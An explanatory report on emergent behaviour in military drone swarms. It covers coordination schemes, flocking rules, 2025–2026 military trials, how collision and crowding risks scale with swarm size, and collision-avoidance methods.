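# Emergent Behaviour in Military Swarms: Collision, Duplication, Escalation and Testing at Scale

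## What is a military swarm, and what makes behaviour emergent?

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles or munitions that coordinate with one another on a shared task, so that no person has to steer each one. These units may fly, drive or sail. Armed forces want swarms mainly for their numbers. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, traces this interest to complex weapons, which are now so expensive that most militaries can afford only a few. Cheap units that share the work would let militaries field large numbers again. She lists missions such as overwhelming air defences, engulfing warships and searching large or built-up areas.

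"Swarm" has no settled meaning. *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), offers a working definition in which the robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Under this definition, a swarm could have two robots or thousands. Verbruggen also emphasises communication and coordination within the group, and suggests "proto-swarm" for an attack by many systems that lack such coordination.

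Many impressive drone displays are not swarms in this sense. In a drone light show, each aircraft follows a path computed beforehand. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), makes this point about the Chinese shows that lead people to imagine clouds of drones over Taiwan. A group of drones under one operator is harder to classify. After a 2022 trial, the British Army reported that "one person can fly six drones", which describes the operator's workload but not how much the six aircraft coordinated among themselves. A true swarm may also have a single operator, so the number of operators doesn't show whether a group of drones is a swarm.

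A better check is to remove one unit mid-mission. In a scripted group, the others fly on and leave a gap. If one operator directs every aircraft, the gap remains until the operator notices it. In a swarm, the remaining units, or the computer that plans for them, detect the loss and redistribute the work.

### Four forms of coordination

How the members of a swarm divide their work depends on where the allocation happens, and Verbruggen distinguishes four arrangements. Suppose eight aircraft have to photograph a wood that the commander has divided into eight squares.

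Under centralised control, a single leader, which may be a ground computer or one of the aircraft, assigns every square. Under hierarchical coordination, orders pass down through layers. The leader gives the northern half to one aircraft and the southern half to another, and each assigns four squares within its own group. Both arrangements need a central planner, find workable plans quickly and let staff plan the group's behaviour in advance. However, they also need heavy computation, distribute commands slowly and are badly disrupted if the leader drops out.

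In coordination by consensus, the units have no leader and allocate tasks among themselves by voting or by auction. In an auction, each aircraft might broadcast a bid for each square, such as its flying time to get there. If aircraft 3 bids 40 seconds for the north-east square and aircraft 5 bids 55, aircraft 3 takes it, and every aircraft that received both bids computes the same winner. But if aircraft 5 never receives the 40-second bid, it calculates that it has won, and both fly to the same square.

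Emergent coordination also removes the negotiation. Each aircraft follows local rules, which are instructions a unit applies using only its own sensing and messages from nearby units. For instance, an aircraft might head for the nearest ground that no neighbour is covering. UNIDIR compares this to a jazz ensemble, whose musicians coordinate by reacting to one another. The system keeps no list of which aircraft has which square.

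Leaderless swarms are easier to enlarge, have no single point of failure and need little bandwidth, which matters when an enemy is jamming the radio. The drawbacks, in Verbruggen's account, are that each unit decides on local information and the group becomes harder to predict. So the designs that best survive a loss of communications will also be the hardest for a commander to control. Many roboticists would not call a centrally planned group a swarm, but Verbruggen includes such groups because policy debates do. Real designs can also mix the two forms. For example, a central planner may assign a group's targets while each aircraft follows local rules to keep clear of its neighbours.

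### Reynolds's three rules

The standard example of local rules comes from computer animation. In 1987 the American programmer Craig Reynolds published a way to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of any bird. Each simulated bird followed three rules, which engineers now call separation (steer away from neighbours that are too close), alignment (match the neighbours' average velocity) and cohesion (steer towards the neighbours' average position). A common way to combine them is to add three accelerations:

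*a* = *w*₁ Σ (*p* − *p*ⱼ) / |*p* − *p*ⱼ|² + *w*₂ (*v̄* − *v*) + *w*₃ (*p̄* − *p*)

Here *p* and *v* are the unit's own position and velocity, *p*ⱼ is the position of neighbour *j*, and the barred letters are averages over the neighbours. The designer chooses the weights *w*. In the first term, the push away from a neighbour doubles when the gap halves.

In this example, a unit is flying north at 10 metres per second. Neighbour B is 10 metres to its east, flying north at the same speed. Neighbour C is 20 metres ahead of the unit, flying east at the same speed. With weights of 20, 0.4 and 0.1, the rules give the accelerations below, in metres per second squared, with the eastward part first and the northward second. The last column shows the accelerations when B is 5 metres away instead.

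| Rule | B at 10 metres | B at 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | (−2, −1) | (−4, −1) |
| Alignment | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Cohesion | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
| Total | (0.5, −2) | (−1.75, −2) |

In the first case the unit slows and begins to turn right, roughly following C. In the second it slows just as much but turns left, because the push away from B now outweighs everything that draws it east. The unit's computer repeats this calculation many times a second, and the computers on B and C do the same with their own neighbours.

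When a few hundred units start on random headings and follow the same three rules with suitable weights, they gather into a flock that travels one way. If they also have a rule for avoiding obstacles, the flock splits around a tower and rejoins behind it. None of the three rules specifies a flock or a common heading. Nobody chose the heading, which depends on where the units started and which of them happened to be close together. This is emergent behaviour, a pattern of the whole group that arises from interactions between units and isn't written in any single unit's program. With other weights, or more units in the same space, the pattern can change abruptly.

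### Why observers disagree about emergence

Some writers add further conditions. *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (Byrnes and Olson, 2022) describes emergent properties as generally appearing at scale and being hard to predict from the components. It adds that performance becomes apparent only when the system runs, in simulation or in reality, and that the devices' programming contains no concept of the group's overall function. A behaviour can meet some of these conditions and not others.

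How hard a behaviour is to predict depends on who is predicting. An animator who has run Reynolds's rules many times expects the flock, while an operator seeing it for the first time may be surprised. Defining emergence by scale is also difficult. Byrnes and Olson imagine a terrarium in which four ants wander about with little interaction, while 40 or 400 begin to organise themselves. By that standard, a trial with four aircraft could hardly show emergence. Defining emergence as behaviour absent from the program does not depend on the observer, but it includes trivial cases. If every lorry in a convoy keeps 20 metres behind the one in front, the convoy's length appears in no lorry's program, yet anyone can work it out on paper.

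Military buyers use "emergent" even more loosely. In a 2026 call for proposals, the Pentagon asked for "adaptive and emergent behaviors based on environmental feedback", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). The phrase appeared among requirements for target recognition and machine learning, and it seems to mean that an aircraft adjusts to what it encounters, which it could do without a swarm.

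Byrnes and Olson, two officers in a US Air Force flight test squadron, use emergence to divide weapons into two classes. In a direct function weapon, the designers put all the governing logic into the device or the aircraft that delivers it. A missile, for example, leaves the factory with everything it needs to perform within its published limits. In an emergent function weapon, they put that logic into the interactions between devices. One device alone would typically be useless, and the weapon works only when many operate together. To search with direct function systems, staff work out which sensor should look where and when, then write contingency plans. With an emergent function weapon, the search path results from the devices' interactions with each other and the terrain rather than from a plan made beforehand.

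Emergent function is attractive because cheap devices with little power or computing capacity could jointly solve a problem too large for any one of them, much as buyers and sellers arrive at a market price that none of them could calculate. But it is hard to develop. Designers have to search simulations for the rare combinations of settings that produce the behaviour they want, and Byrnes and Olson acknowledge that roboticists who tried this in the 1990s found it hard to predict which behaviour would emerge from their rules. Under their distinction, most current "swarm" weapons are conventional rather than emergent function weapons, because a small drone with an explosive charge can destroy a target by itself, even if it flies with others.

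For safety, the most useful test is whether the behaviour is absent from the units' program, even if it is unremarkable, because an engineer can check one unit's code line by line and still not find what the group will do. Three group effects particularly worry designers and commanders. Units can crowd together and collide even when each follows a spacing rule. Duplication occurs when several units unintentionally do the same task, strike the same target or count the same piece of evidence. Escalation occurs when one mistaken shot or alarm sets off neighbouring units until the engagements grow in number, intensity or area beyond what the commander intended.

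### Programmes and trials in 2025 and 2026

The swarms that armed forces have been testing are small. Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory, has given the Army a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. It first tried two industry designs, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. The first phase ended in April 2026, according to a ministerial answer reported by Forces News. The Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with the aircraft and plans more into 2027. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters describes true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups", a definition that allows for a central planner. Dstl's announcement does not include the number of operators or faults.

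British, American and Australian soldiers also flew swarms over Salisbury Plain in the Army Warfighting Experiment of 2026. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), an Australian operator called the software "pretty simple", explaining that the drones flew to a sector, the software divided it up, and the drones scanned it and sent back images. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes the ability of the three countries' swarms to share data as the experiment's biggest achievement.

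The American programme is Swarm Forge, under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator commanded four small attack drones, some carrying plastic explosive, against a column of inflatable tanks. A lead drone guided the other three. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) adds that a defence official, when asked, did not say whether the drones had used AI.

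The office then asked industry for more: at least four aircraft in the air at once, control software that works across several manufacturers, and decentralised control, so that losing one machine would not stop the rest. DefenseScoop reported that it wanted "minimal operator intervention" and also "meaningful human command", and it aimed to have tested packages ready to move to operational units within 90 days. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the office picked 25 firms from 133 submissions to demonstrate or observe at Camp Blanding in late June. Lockheed Martin says that its swarm software "successfully" showed offensive and defensive capabilities there, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a vendor's summary that doesn't give the number of aircraft or failures.

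In a $100 million contest, the Pentagon is seeking swarms that obey voice commands. OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google withdrew from the contest in February after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). The US Air Force also wants AI-controlled swarms to guard its bases (Peck, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*, 2026).

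### Does true swarming exist yet?

In August 2025, Bates and Quick wrote in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could* that they had interviewed at least a hundred specialists and seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". They define a swarm as a distributed system whose units keep synchronising a shared picture of the situation and jointly decide what to do next, without a central controller or designated leader, even as individual units fail. This excludes light shows, leader-follower teams and a hundred drones controlled by one person. Bates has a commercial interest in this definition because she founded and runs Cachai, a start-up that licenses distributed-systems software for national security. The article urges the Pentagon to require such software in its contracts.

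The definition is also narrow, because it describes coordination by consensus and leaves out swarms that run on local rules alone, even though the article compares swarms to ants, bees and slime mould. An ant colony keeps no synchronised picture, so it would not meet the definition, and neither would Reynolds's flock.

Even so, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. RUSI describes current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation and reports no use of swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, where a specialist called the combat swarm "the holy grail". The Camp Blanding drones followed a leader. RTVI, citing Bloomberg, describes a demonstration in Maryland by the software company Auterion in which five quadcopters took off and formed a V. But the operator then pointed out a tank and assigned each drone its own part of it, and the drones steered themselves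 to the target and struck it with chalk charges. Auterion's chief executive says a person must currently confirm any target the software selects. In October, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested four ground vehicles at Fort Knox, which it said "worked as a team" in looking for a simulated enemy. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that a human operator had to approve any engagement.

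Two company demonstrations come closer to what Bates and Quick describe. AeroVironment and Applied Intuition flew several Mayhem 10 loitering munitions, which circle before they strike. The munitions shared out tasks and responded to new threats while a person watched, according to GSMinfo's *Один оператор — целый рой*, a Russian-language report that relays the companies' claims. The companies have not said how many munitions one operator can control. In the second demonstration, L3Harris and Shield AI drones located an unknown radio emitter, pooled their sensor data and rerouted the aircraft behind them around the danger, without an operator's command. Their network is supposed to keep working when some of its members fail, which is close to what Bates and Quick specify. GSMinfo's *Рій без пілота* notes that this demonstration took place under controlled conditions and did not involve the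 use of weapons. Neither account establishes that the units decided jointly, without a leader.

So the strict claim still holds for combat, though the L3Harris test has weakened it a little for exercises. On the looser definition, under which units need only coordinate towards a shared task, swarms of roughly four to ten units do exist. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a January 2025 demonstration with ten quadcopters. That is far fewer than the 100 Perdix drones that, according to RUSI, were demonstrated from an F-18 in 2016. Planners have much larger groups in mind. Nathan Ecelbarger, president of the US National Drone Association, which helped to run the Camp Blanding test, told DefenseScoop that higher levels of command could face swarms of hundreds or more. Trials with four or eight aircraft provide little direct evidence of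 how such groups would behave.

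## Why can more units make a safe swarm unsafe?

A swarm that flies safely with ten units can fail with a hundred, even if every unit runs the same code. Each added unit can get in the way of all the others, and the group can switch abruptly from one pattern of movement to another. Faults that are rare in a small group can also occur every hour in a large one. These problems need different remedies. For example, spreading the units out relieves crowding but doesn't prevent faults caused by worn motors.

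### Pairs multiply faster than units

A conflict, such as two aircraft passing too close, involves two units, so the number of possible conflicts depends on the number of pairs. A swarm of *n* units contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each unit can pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a conflict in any hour of flight.

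| Units | Pairs | Expected conflicts per hour in a fixed area | Average time between them | Expected conflicts per hour if the area grows with the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.00045 | 93 days | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.05 | 20 hours | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5 | 12 minutes | 0.05 |

A team that flew the ten-unit swarm for 100 hours would have less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing a conflict. With a thousand units in the same airspace, it would see one every 12 minutes on average.

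The fixed-area figures assume that any two units can meet. If ten times as many units get ten times the area, a given pair is about a tenth as likely to meet, and total conflicts grow roughly in proportion to the number of units. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) offers some support for this. Its linear model of how foraging robots obstruct one another agreed closely with experiments when density stayed constant and there were many robots.

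Density is rarely constant throughout a real mission. A swarm may search a wide area but still bunch up at its launch site or over a target. In a crowd, one unit's swerve can put it in the path of another, so assuming a constant risk per pair is probably too optimistic.

### Abrupt changes in a flock

Conflicts in the table increase smoothly, but the behaviour of a whole group may change abruptly when a rule's strength, the density or the group size passes a critical value. Such a change is called a phase transition. Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues give an example in *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*. As the drones' radio range shrinks, performance declines steadily at first, but at some point the swarm falls apart.

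In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in real aircraft. On two windy days in April 2025 they flew ten half-kilogram quadcopters near Bordeaux, inside a virtual circle 50 metres across. Each drone reacted only to the two neighbours with the most influence on it. The team varied two settings, the alignment gain and the attraction gain. The alignment gain set how strongly each drone turned to match its neighbours' headings. The attraction gain set how strongly it turned towards distant neighbours, or away from any within about 6.5 metres. These gains work much like the weights in Reynolds's rules, with attraction covering both cohesion and separation. Apart from this repulsion at close range, the drones had no way to avoid colliding with each other.

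To measure alignment, the team calculated the group's polarisation. For each drone they took an arrow *e* of length one along its direction of flight, added the arrows together, and divided the length of the result by the number of drones, *N*:

*P* = |*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ| / *N*

If all the drones fly the same way, *P* is 1. For ten drones on random headings, it is about 0.28. The team also recorded how far the drones spread from the centre of the group, the smallest gap between any two, and how much *P* fluctuated while the gains stayed fixed. Large fluctuations mark the critical region, where the group keeps switching between order and disorder. By analogy with physics, the size of the fluctuations also indicates how strongly the group will react to a disturbance.

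With attraction fixed at 0.5, the team raised the alignment gain in steps from 0.025 to 0.4. At low gains the drones stayed in a loose cluster with no common heading, and at high gains they flew as an aligned school. In simulation, with 100 five-minute runs at each setting, the critical region lay between gains of 0.05 and 0.075, and polarisation levelled off at 0.1. In the field, the critical region ran from 0.1 to 0.2. An engineer who chose 0.1 in the simulator to get a steady formation would therefore have put the real drones at the edge of the unstable critical region.

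Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified flight model, which represented each drone's delay in reaching a commanded position with a single time constant of 1.1 seconds. They blame the extra noise in the field on radio delays, transmission errors and gusts, none of which the simulator included. The field data are also limited. The baseline flights held each gain for about a minute at a time, and one reading, at a gain of 0.175, does not fit the trend.

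The team then simulated 20 drones. Doubling the group roughly doubled the alignment gain at which fluctuations peaked and the gain at which polarisation levelled off. So a setting that just brings ten simulated drones into line would leave twenty in disorder, even with the same code. The transition was also sharper in the larger group, which leaves less warning as a setting drifts towards it. This size effect comes only from simulation, and comparing 10 drones with 20 does not establish that the required gain keeps rising in proportion up to 100 drones.

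#### What happened when an intruder approached

In another set of flights, an eleventh drone repeatedly flew towards the centre of the group. At a gain of 0.225, just above the critical region in the field, the drones turned away together when it approached head-on, and polarisation dropped sharply. An approach from the side also broke up their alignment. In both cases the drones realigned within five or six seconds.

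The field measurements of spacing were too noisy to show a trend, but simulation gave a clearer picture. Without an intruder, the minimum distance between drones was greatest in the critical region, so disorder was not dangerous in itself. An intruder reversed this by sharply reducing the minimum distance in the critical region, while an aligned school opened up by about a metre to let it pass.

Verdoucq and colleagues nevertheless see a benefit in flying near the transition. Their simulated drones opened large gaps there, as loose clusters did. They also changed velocity almost as much as aligned schools and recovered much faster. An operator could therefore raise the gain for steady transit and lower it when the group might have to scatter. In the field, however, the drones took about 15 seconds to loosen, compared with about 5 to align.

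They acknowledge that the same sensitivity makes the group more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings. This is a serious drawback for a military swarm, because an enemy may be able to cause such errors on purpose. The flights did not test how drones would cope with only their own sensors and radios, because the drones received commands through a ground station about twice a second.

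The paper cites similar limits in earlier flights of fixed-wing drones, where the flock broke up abruptly if designers had not matched radio range to turning rate. Hildmann and colleagues recommend mapping a swarm's behaviour against density, communication range and noise to find its tipping points before use. The results from Bordeaux suggest that engineers should repeat this mapping for each group size and check it in flight.

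### Crowding and falling returns

Long before anything collides, crowding can reduce what a swarm gets done. Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan modelled this with robots that search an arena for pucks and carry them to a home area. Whenever two robots come within sensing range, they stop, turn and move off, which takes time. In *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, the average time to carry a puck home is

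*T* = *T*₀ (1 + *a* *τ* *N*)

where *T*₀ is the time without obstruction, *a* the rate of meeting other robots near home, *τ* the time lost per encounter and *N* the number of robots. With the model's values of 16 seconds, 0.08 and 3 seconds, the trip takes about 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 seconds in a group of ten. Twice as many robots on that trip would deliver only about 30 per cent more pucks per minute.

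Even that is optimistic, because in simulations with one to ten robots, a robot in a larger group often needed several avoidance moves to get clear of a single encounter. Lerman and Galstyan therefore let *τ* increase with group size. Adding robots then shortened the job only up to an optimal number, beyond which it took longer. Efficiency per robot fell with every robot added, even while the group was still getting faster.

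Hamann (2012), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, models swarm performance more generally as the product of cooperation and interference. The cooperation term grows as a power of the number of robots, while the interference term shrinks exponentially with that number. The exponential is plausible because, at high density, one robot's avoidance manoeuvre can set off manoeuvres by several others. The formula matched the averages well when Hamann fitted it to four simulated or published robot tasks.

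However, the averages hid differences between runs in one task, in which robots that could detect a light but not its direction had to reach it as a group. Below about 15 robots, the group's speed clustered around a single value, which rose with the number of robots. With about 15 or more, some groups moved quickly towards the light, while others made constant U-turns and barely moved. The simulation had no random noise, so only the robots' starting positions and headings determined which happened.

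*Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (Kuckling, Luckey, Hamann and colleagues, 2023) reports the same split in a simulation of a planned warehouse, where thousands of small carriers travel on overhead rails. Throughput rose steadily with the rate of arrivals until about 10,000 an hour, when a few of the 96 runs at each rate began to end in gridlock. As the rate rose further, more runs gridlocked, until all of them did. Before that point, some runs achieved maximum throughput while others, under the same conditions, delivered almost nothing. In a third task, in which robots nudged objects towards a goal, performance peaked at about six robots. With ten or more, some runs succeeded and others jammed.

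If half of a swarm's test runs succeed and half jam, the average is a mediocre result that no run produced. A short trial can also miss the jams. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 59 per cent chance that five runs will show no collapse. Kuckling and colleagues speculate that a real installation near its critical size may perform well for a long time before it fails, and they support this with mathematical models and simulations.

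Withdrawing some robots to relieve crowding may cause a sudden jump in performance when the group is near the critical size. With some settings, one of the models has a range of group sizes at which both free movement and congestion are stable, and the group's history determines which one occurs, so removing the last few robots to arrive might not clear a jam. All three simulated tasks took place on the ground or on rails. Aircraft can also avoid one another vertically, so the critical numbers would not apply to them, but they also compete for radio channels and landing space.

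### Rare faults in a thousand robots

Larger swarms also have faults more often. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a motor fault in any hour, independently of the others. The chance of at least one fault in that hour is 1 per cent for 10 units, about 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. A fault that testers of a ten-unit swarm would see about once in 100 hours would occur, on average, once an hour in a swarm of 1,000. A shared cause, such as jamming or a software error, could disable many units together, a risk that this calculation greatly understates because it treats faults as independent.

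The Kilobot experiment of 2014 is the classic demonstration with real machines. Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard built 1,024 robots, each about three centimetres across, that shuffled over a table on vibrating motors and exchanged infrared messages with their neighbours. Four specially programmed robots marked the starting point. The others all carried the same program and a picture of the target shape. They left the edge of the initial pack a few at a time, crept around it and filled the shape layer by layer, working out their positions from their distances to robots already in place.

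The team could prove that the method would produce the correct shape, but the proof did not include problems caused by the physical robots. Motors stuck, and robots pushed one another out of position without being able to sense it. One stuck robot could block every robot following the same edge, and a displaced robot could pass its position error on to robots that measured their own positions from it. In a small group, the researchers could find a badly adjusted robot and correct it by hand, but this took too long with a thousand robots.

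The crowd also produced patterns that idealised models had not predicted. Traffic jams built up behind slow robots. Moving robots knocked stationary ones, which left sharp corners in the pack, and those corners led to more collisions. "A simulation can only go so far", Nagpal said in Harvard's news release, *Autonomous robots* (2014). The release says the physical robots helped the team recognise and prevent failures at this scale.

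The experiment succeeded because its designers planned for faults as a routine part of operation. The robots checked on their neighbours, so that a stuck robot could restart its motors or signal others to go around it, and a displaced one could recalculate its position. The full swarm completed two shapes without human intervention, each in about 12 hours. But a motor failure is more dangerous in a drone, which falls or drifts into its neighbours' path instead of stopping harmlessly on a table as a Kilobot does.

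### When do more units help?

Adding units helps most when they can work apart. In Lerman and Galstyan's arena, the home area was at the edge, and returning robots crowded together there. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts this with work by the roboticist Ken Sugawara and colleagues, who put home in the centre. When their robots did not communicate, the time they took to finish was inversely proportional to their number. The gain from adding robots was usually even greater when a robot that had found a puck called others over. The different layouts probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

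Some jobs need several units at once. In another experiment, groups of two to six robots had to pull four sticks out of holes, and each stick took two robots. A robot that found a stick held it and waited for help. If three robots were programmed to wait indefinitely, each could end up holding a different stick, leaving none free to help. With more robots than sticks, at least one was always free, so this deadlock could not occur.

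Extra units can also improve a group's judgement. If each of several drones has a 60 per cent chance of identifying a vehicle correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 drones and 98 per cent with 101. This benefit disappears if all the drones make the same mistake, for example because they run the same faulty recognition software.

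Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, show that such a vote can either gain or lose from extra robots. Their simulated robots sampled a floor of black and white tiles and voted on which colour covered more of it. When the robots could pass through one another, accuracy rose with numbers and then levelled off. When they physically blocked one another, it rose, peaked and fell. They describe the second case with a formula borrowed from parallel computing:

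*C* = *n* / (1 + *α*(*n* − 1) + *β* *n*(*n* − 1))

Here *α* stands for competition over shared resources and *β* for the overhead of keeping the group coordinated. The last term contains *n*(*n* − 1), twice the number of pairs, so it grows much faster than the swarm. With illustrative values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.001 for *β*, performance peaks at about 31 units, which together do nine times the work of one unit. A hundred units do slightly less work than ten units do.

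Engineers therefore have to find the swarm size at which performance peaks for each task and place. *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles* (2019) proposes repeatedly doubling a simulated swarm, up to 10,000 robots, and measuring the performance lost to collision avoidance each time. If the loss less than doubles, the control method still works at that size. Tests have to go past the size at which performance starts to fall. In an illustrative example from *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), 60 robots collect 65 items, 100 collect 74 and 150 collect 69, so a tester who stopped at 100 would miss the decline.

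## How do local rules cause collisions and crowding?

When units collide despite a spacing rule, they have often followed the rule correctly. The cause may be a second rule that pulls them together, evasive moves by neighbouring units that cancel each other out, or outdated position data.

Units can crowd together even when their rule doesn't tell them to approach each other. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, gave small robots one rule: turn left while the sensor detects anything, and otherwise turn right. In simulation, some combinations of speed and turning rate produced a steady rotating circle, while others produced clusters that collided or groups that drifted apart. The simulator was only a rough guide, matching just five of nine tests with real robots.

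### A shared goal

The simplest way to crowd a swarm is to send every unit to the same place. The spacing rule then has to counteract a constant pull toward that place, which adds up across the units.

Suppose one drone hovers over a target and ten more queue behind it. The goal rule accelerates each of the ten towards the target at 2 metres per second squared. Neighbours push each other apart with an acceleration of 20/*d*, where *d* is the gap in metres, and each drone reacts only to the drones directly ahead and behind. The last drone has only its own pull to balance, so it settles 10 metres behind the next one. The drone ahead of it has to balance its own pull and the push from behind, 4 in total, so it settles 5 metres behind its neighbour. The total rises by 2 with each drone closer to the target, so the drone directly behind the hovering one has to balance 20 and stops 1 metre away.

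Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, describe a similar "pressure" when a flock reaches a wall, and compare it to the crush in a panicking crowd. The pressure grows with flock size and can make the gaps at the front dangerously small. They suggest placing obstacles inside the arena to stop it building up.

The spacing rule may also start too late. *SkySim* (2026) describes a test in which ten simulated drones were ordered to converge on one point. Repulsion began only after drones crossed the 0.8-metre separation limit, so their separation briefly fell just below it. The limit therefore needs a margin above the distance at which drones touch.

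In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots*, Shrestha, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) measured how much the goal itself matters. They simulated robots 6 centimetres long in an arena 80 centimetres square. Each robot planned its path a short way ahead, exchanged plans with its nearest neighbours and tried to keep its centre 7 centimetres from theirs. The team ran each setting ten times, for 15 simulated minutes.

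| Robots | Average contacts per run when all head for a moving light |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1 |
| 50 | about 420 |
| 100 | about 36,500 |
| 137 (the most that fit at full spacing) | about 86,000 |

When the number of robots heading for a light doubled from 50 to 100, the number of possible pairs rose fourfold, but contacts rose 87-fold. The same 100 robots made only about 350 contacts when they circled the light instead, and about 2,700 with no light at all. Changing the task alone changed the number of contacts by a factor of about 100. Shrestha and colleagues also compared six ways of enforcing separation, all based on barrier functions, and with 100 robots the best and worst differed by a factor of only about three.

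A group that is more spread out can still have more collisions. With only ten robots, the group without a light was the most spread out of the three, but it averaged 25 contacts while the other two had none. Its robots wandered on random headings and met at sharp angles, whereas robots that shared a goal were already travelling the same way when they came close. The simulated ground robots could touch, separate and carry on, so the counts don't predict losses among drones. The effect of the task should still apply to drones, because it comes from the geometry of the paths.

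If robots crowd together because they share a destination, giving them several destinations should help. In simulations reported in *A Scalable and Adaptable Multiple-Place Foraging Algorithm for Ant-Inspired Robot Swarms* (2016), robots spent less time avoiding each other when they had several collection points than when they all returned to one.

### Attraction that outweighs repulsion

Cohesion can have the same effect without any shared destination. Under Reynolds's rules, two drones a distance *d* apart push each other away with an acceleration of *w*₁/*d* and pull each other in with *w*₃*d*. The forces balance at

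*d* = √(*w*₁/*w*₃)

With a repulsion weight of 20 and a cohesion weight of 0.1, the drones settle about 14 metres apart. If an engineer raises the cohesion weight to 0.4 to hold the group together better in wind, they settle 7 metres apart. This halves the margin for a gust or a position error, even though the repulsion weight hasn't changed.

False position data can cause crashes when drones try to stay in formation. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes two simulated cases in which deceptive satellite-navigation signals led to crashes by drones that were not receiving them. In the first, the signals led one drone away from its group. A neighbour followed to restore the formation and hit an obstacle, because the control algorithm gave formation priority over collision avoidance. In the second, one drone became immobilised and another flew into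 it.

### Dodging the same way

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step back, and remain in each other's way. Small measurement errors can make drones do the same. Suppose two drones approach head-on along a north–south line, and each one's data places the other slightly to the west. Both dodge east, and if they move by the same amount, they are still on a collision course. According to Vásárhelyi and colleagues, satellite positioning is typically wrong by 2 to 3 metres, so such errors are common.

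Many collision-avoidance methods begin with the velocity obstacle, which Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller described in 1998. In a simple example, drone A is flying north at 20 metres per second, and drone B is 100 metres north of it, flying south at the same speed. Their centres must stay at least 10 metres apart.

Drone A must stay outside a circle with a radius of 10 metres around drone B. Two straight lines from A that just touch the sides of the circle enclose a narrow cone. If A's velocity relative to B, here 40 metres per second due north, points into the cone, A will enter the circle unless one of the drones changes course. Shifting the cone by B's own velocity gives the set of velocities that A must not choose. Most software looks only a few seconds ahead, which cuts off the tip of the cone and permits slow approaches.

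In this example the arrow runs straight up the middle of the cone, and the smallest change that moves it to the edge is 40 × 10/100, or 4 metres per second, almost directly sideways. With the plain method, each drone calculates as if the other will hold its course, so both make the full change. If they move to opposite sides, their combined correction is twice what is necessary. At the next update, A's and B's original velocities both lie outside the cone again, so both drones return to their old courses. The conflict then reappears, and the drones weave towards each other.

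Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, stops the weaving by splitting the correction between the two drones. A changes its velocity by 2 metres per second to one side and B by 2 metres per second to the other. On A's map of possible velocities, A's share becomes a straight line with the permitted velocities on one side. Every neighbour adds another line, and A takes the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that all the lines permit. The drones don't negotiate; each needs to know only the other's position, velocity and size, and that the other is running the same calculation. An exact head-on meeting also needs a tie-break, such as always turning right.

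#### When the assumptions fail

If B holds its course instead of making its half of the correction, A's half takes it past B at 5 metres instead of 10. A can recalculate, but each time it makes only half of the remaining correction, with less distance left in which to make it. The simulations in *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) compared three arrangements for crewed and uncrewed aircraft in crowded airspace. Aircraft breached the minimum separation less often when both kinds manoeuvred than when only one kind did.

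If the drones share their positions and velocities by radio, jamming cuts off that data. Cameras or radar could replace the radio link, though usually at shorter range. A gust that hits only one of two drones changes their relative motion, and can easily exceed a correction of 2 metres per second. A steady wind that carries both equally does not affect their relative motion.

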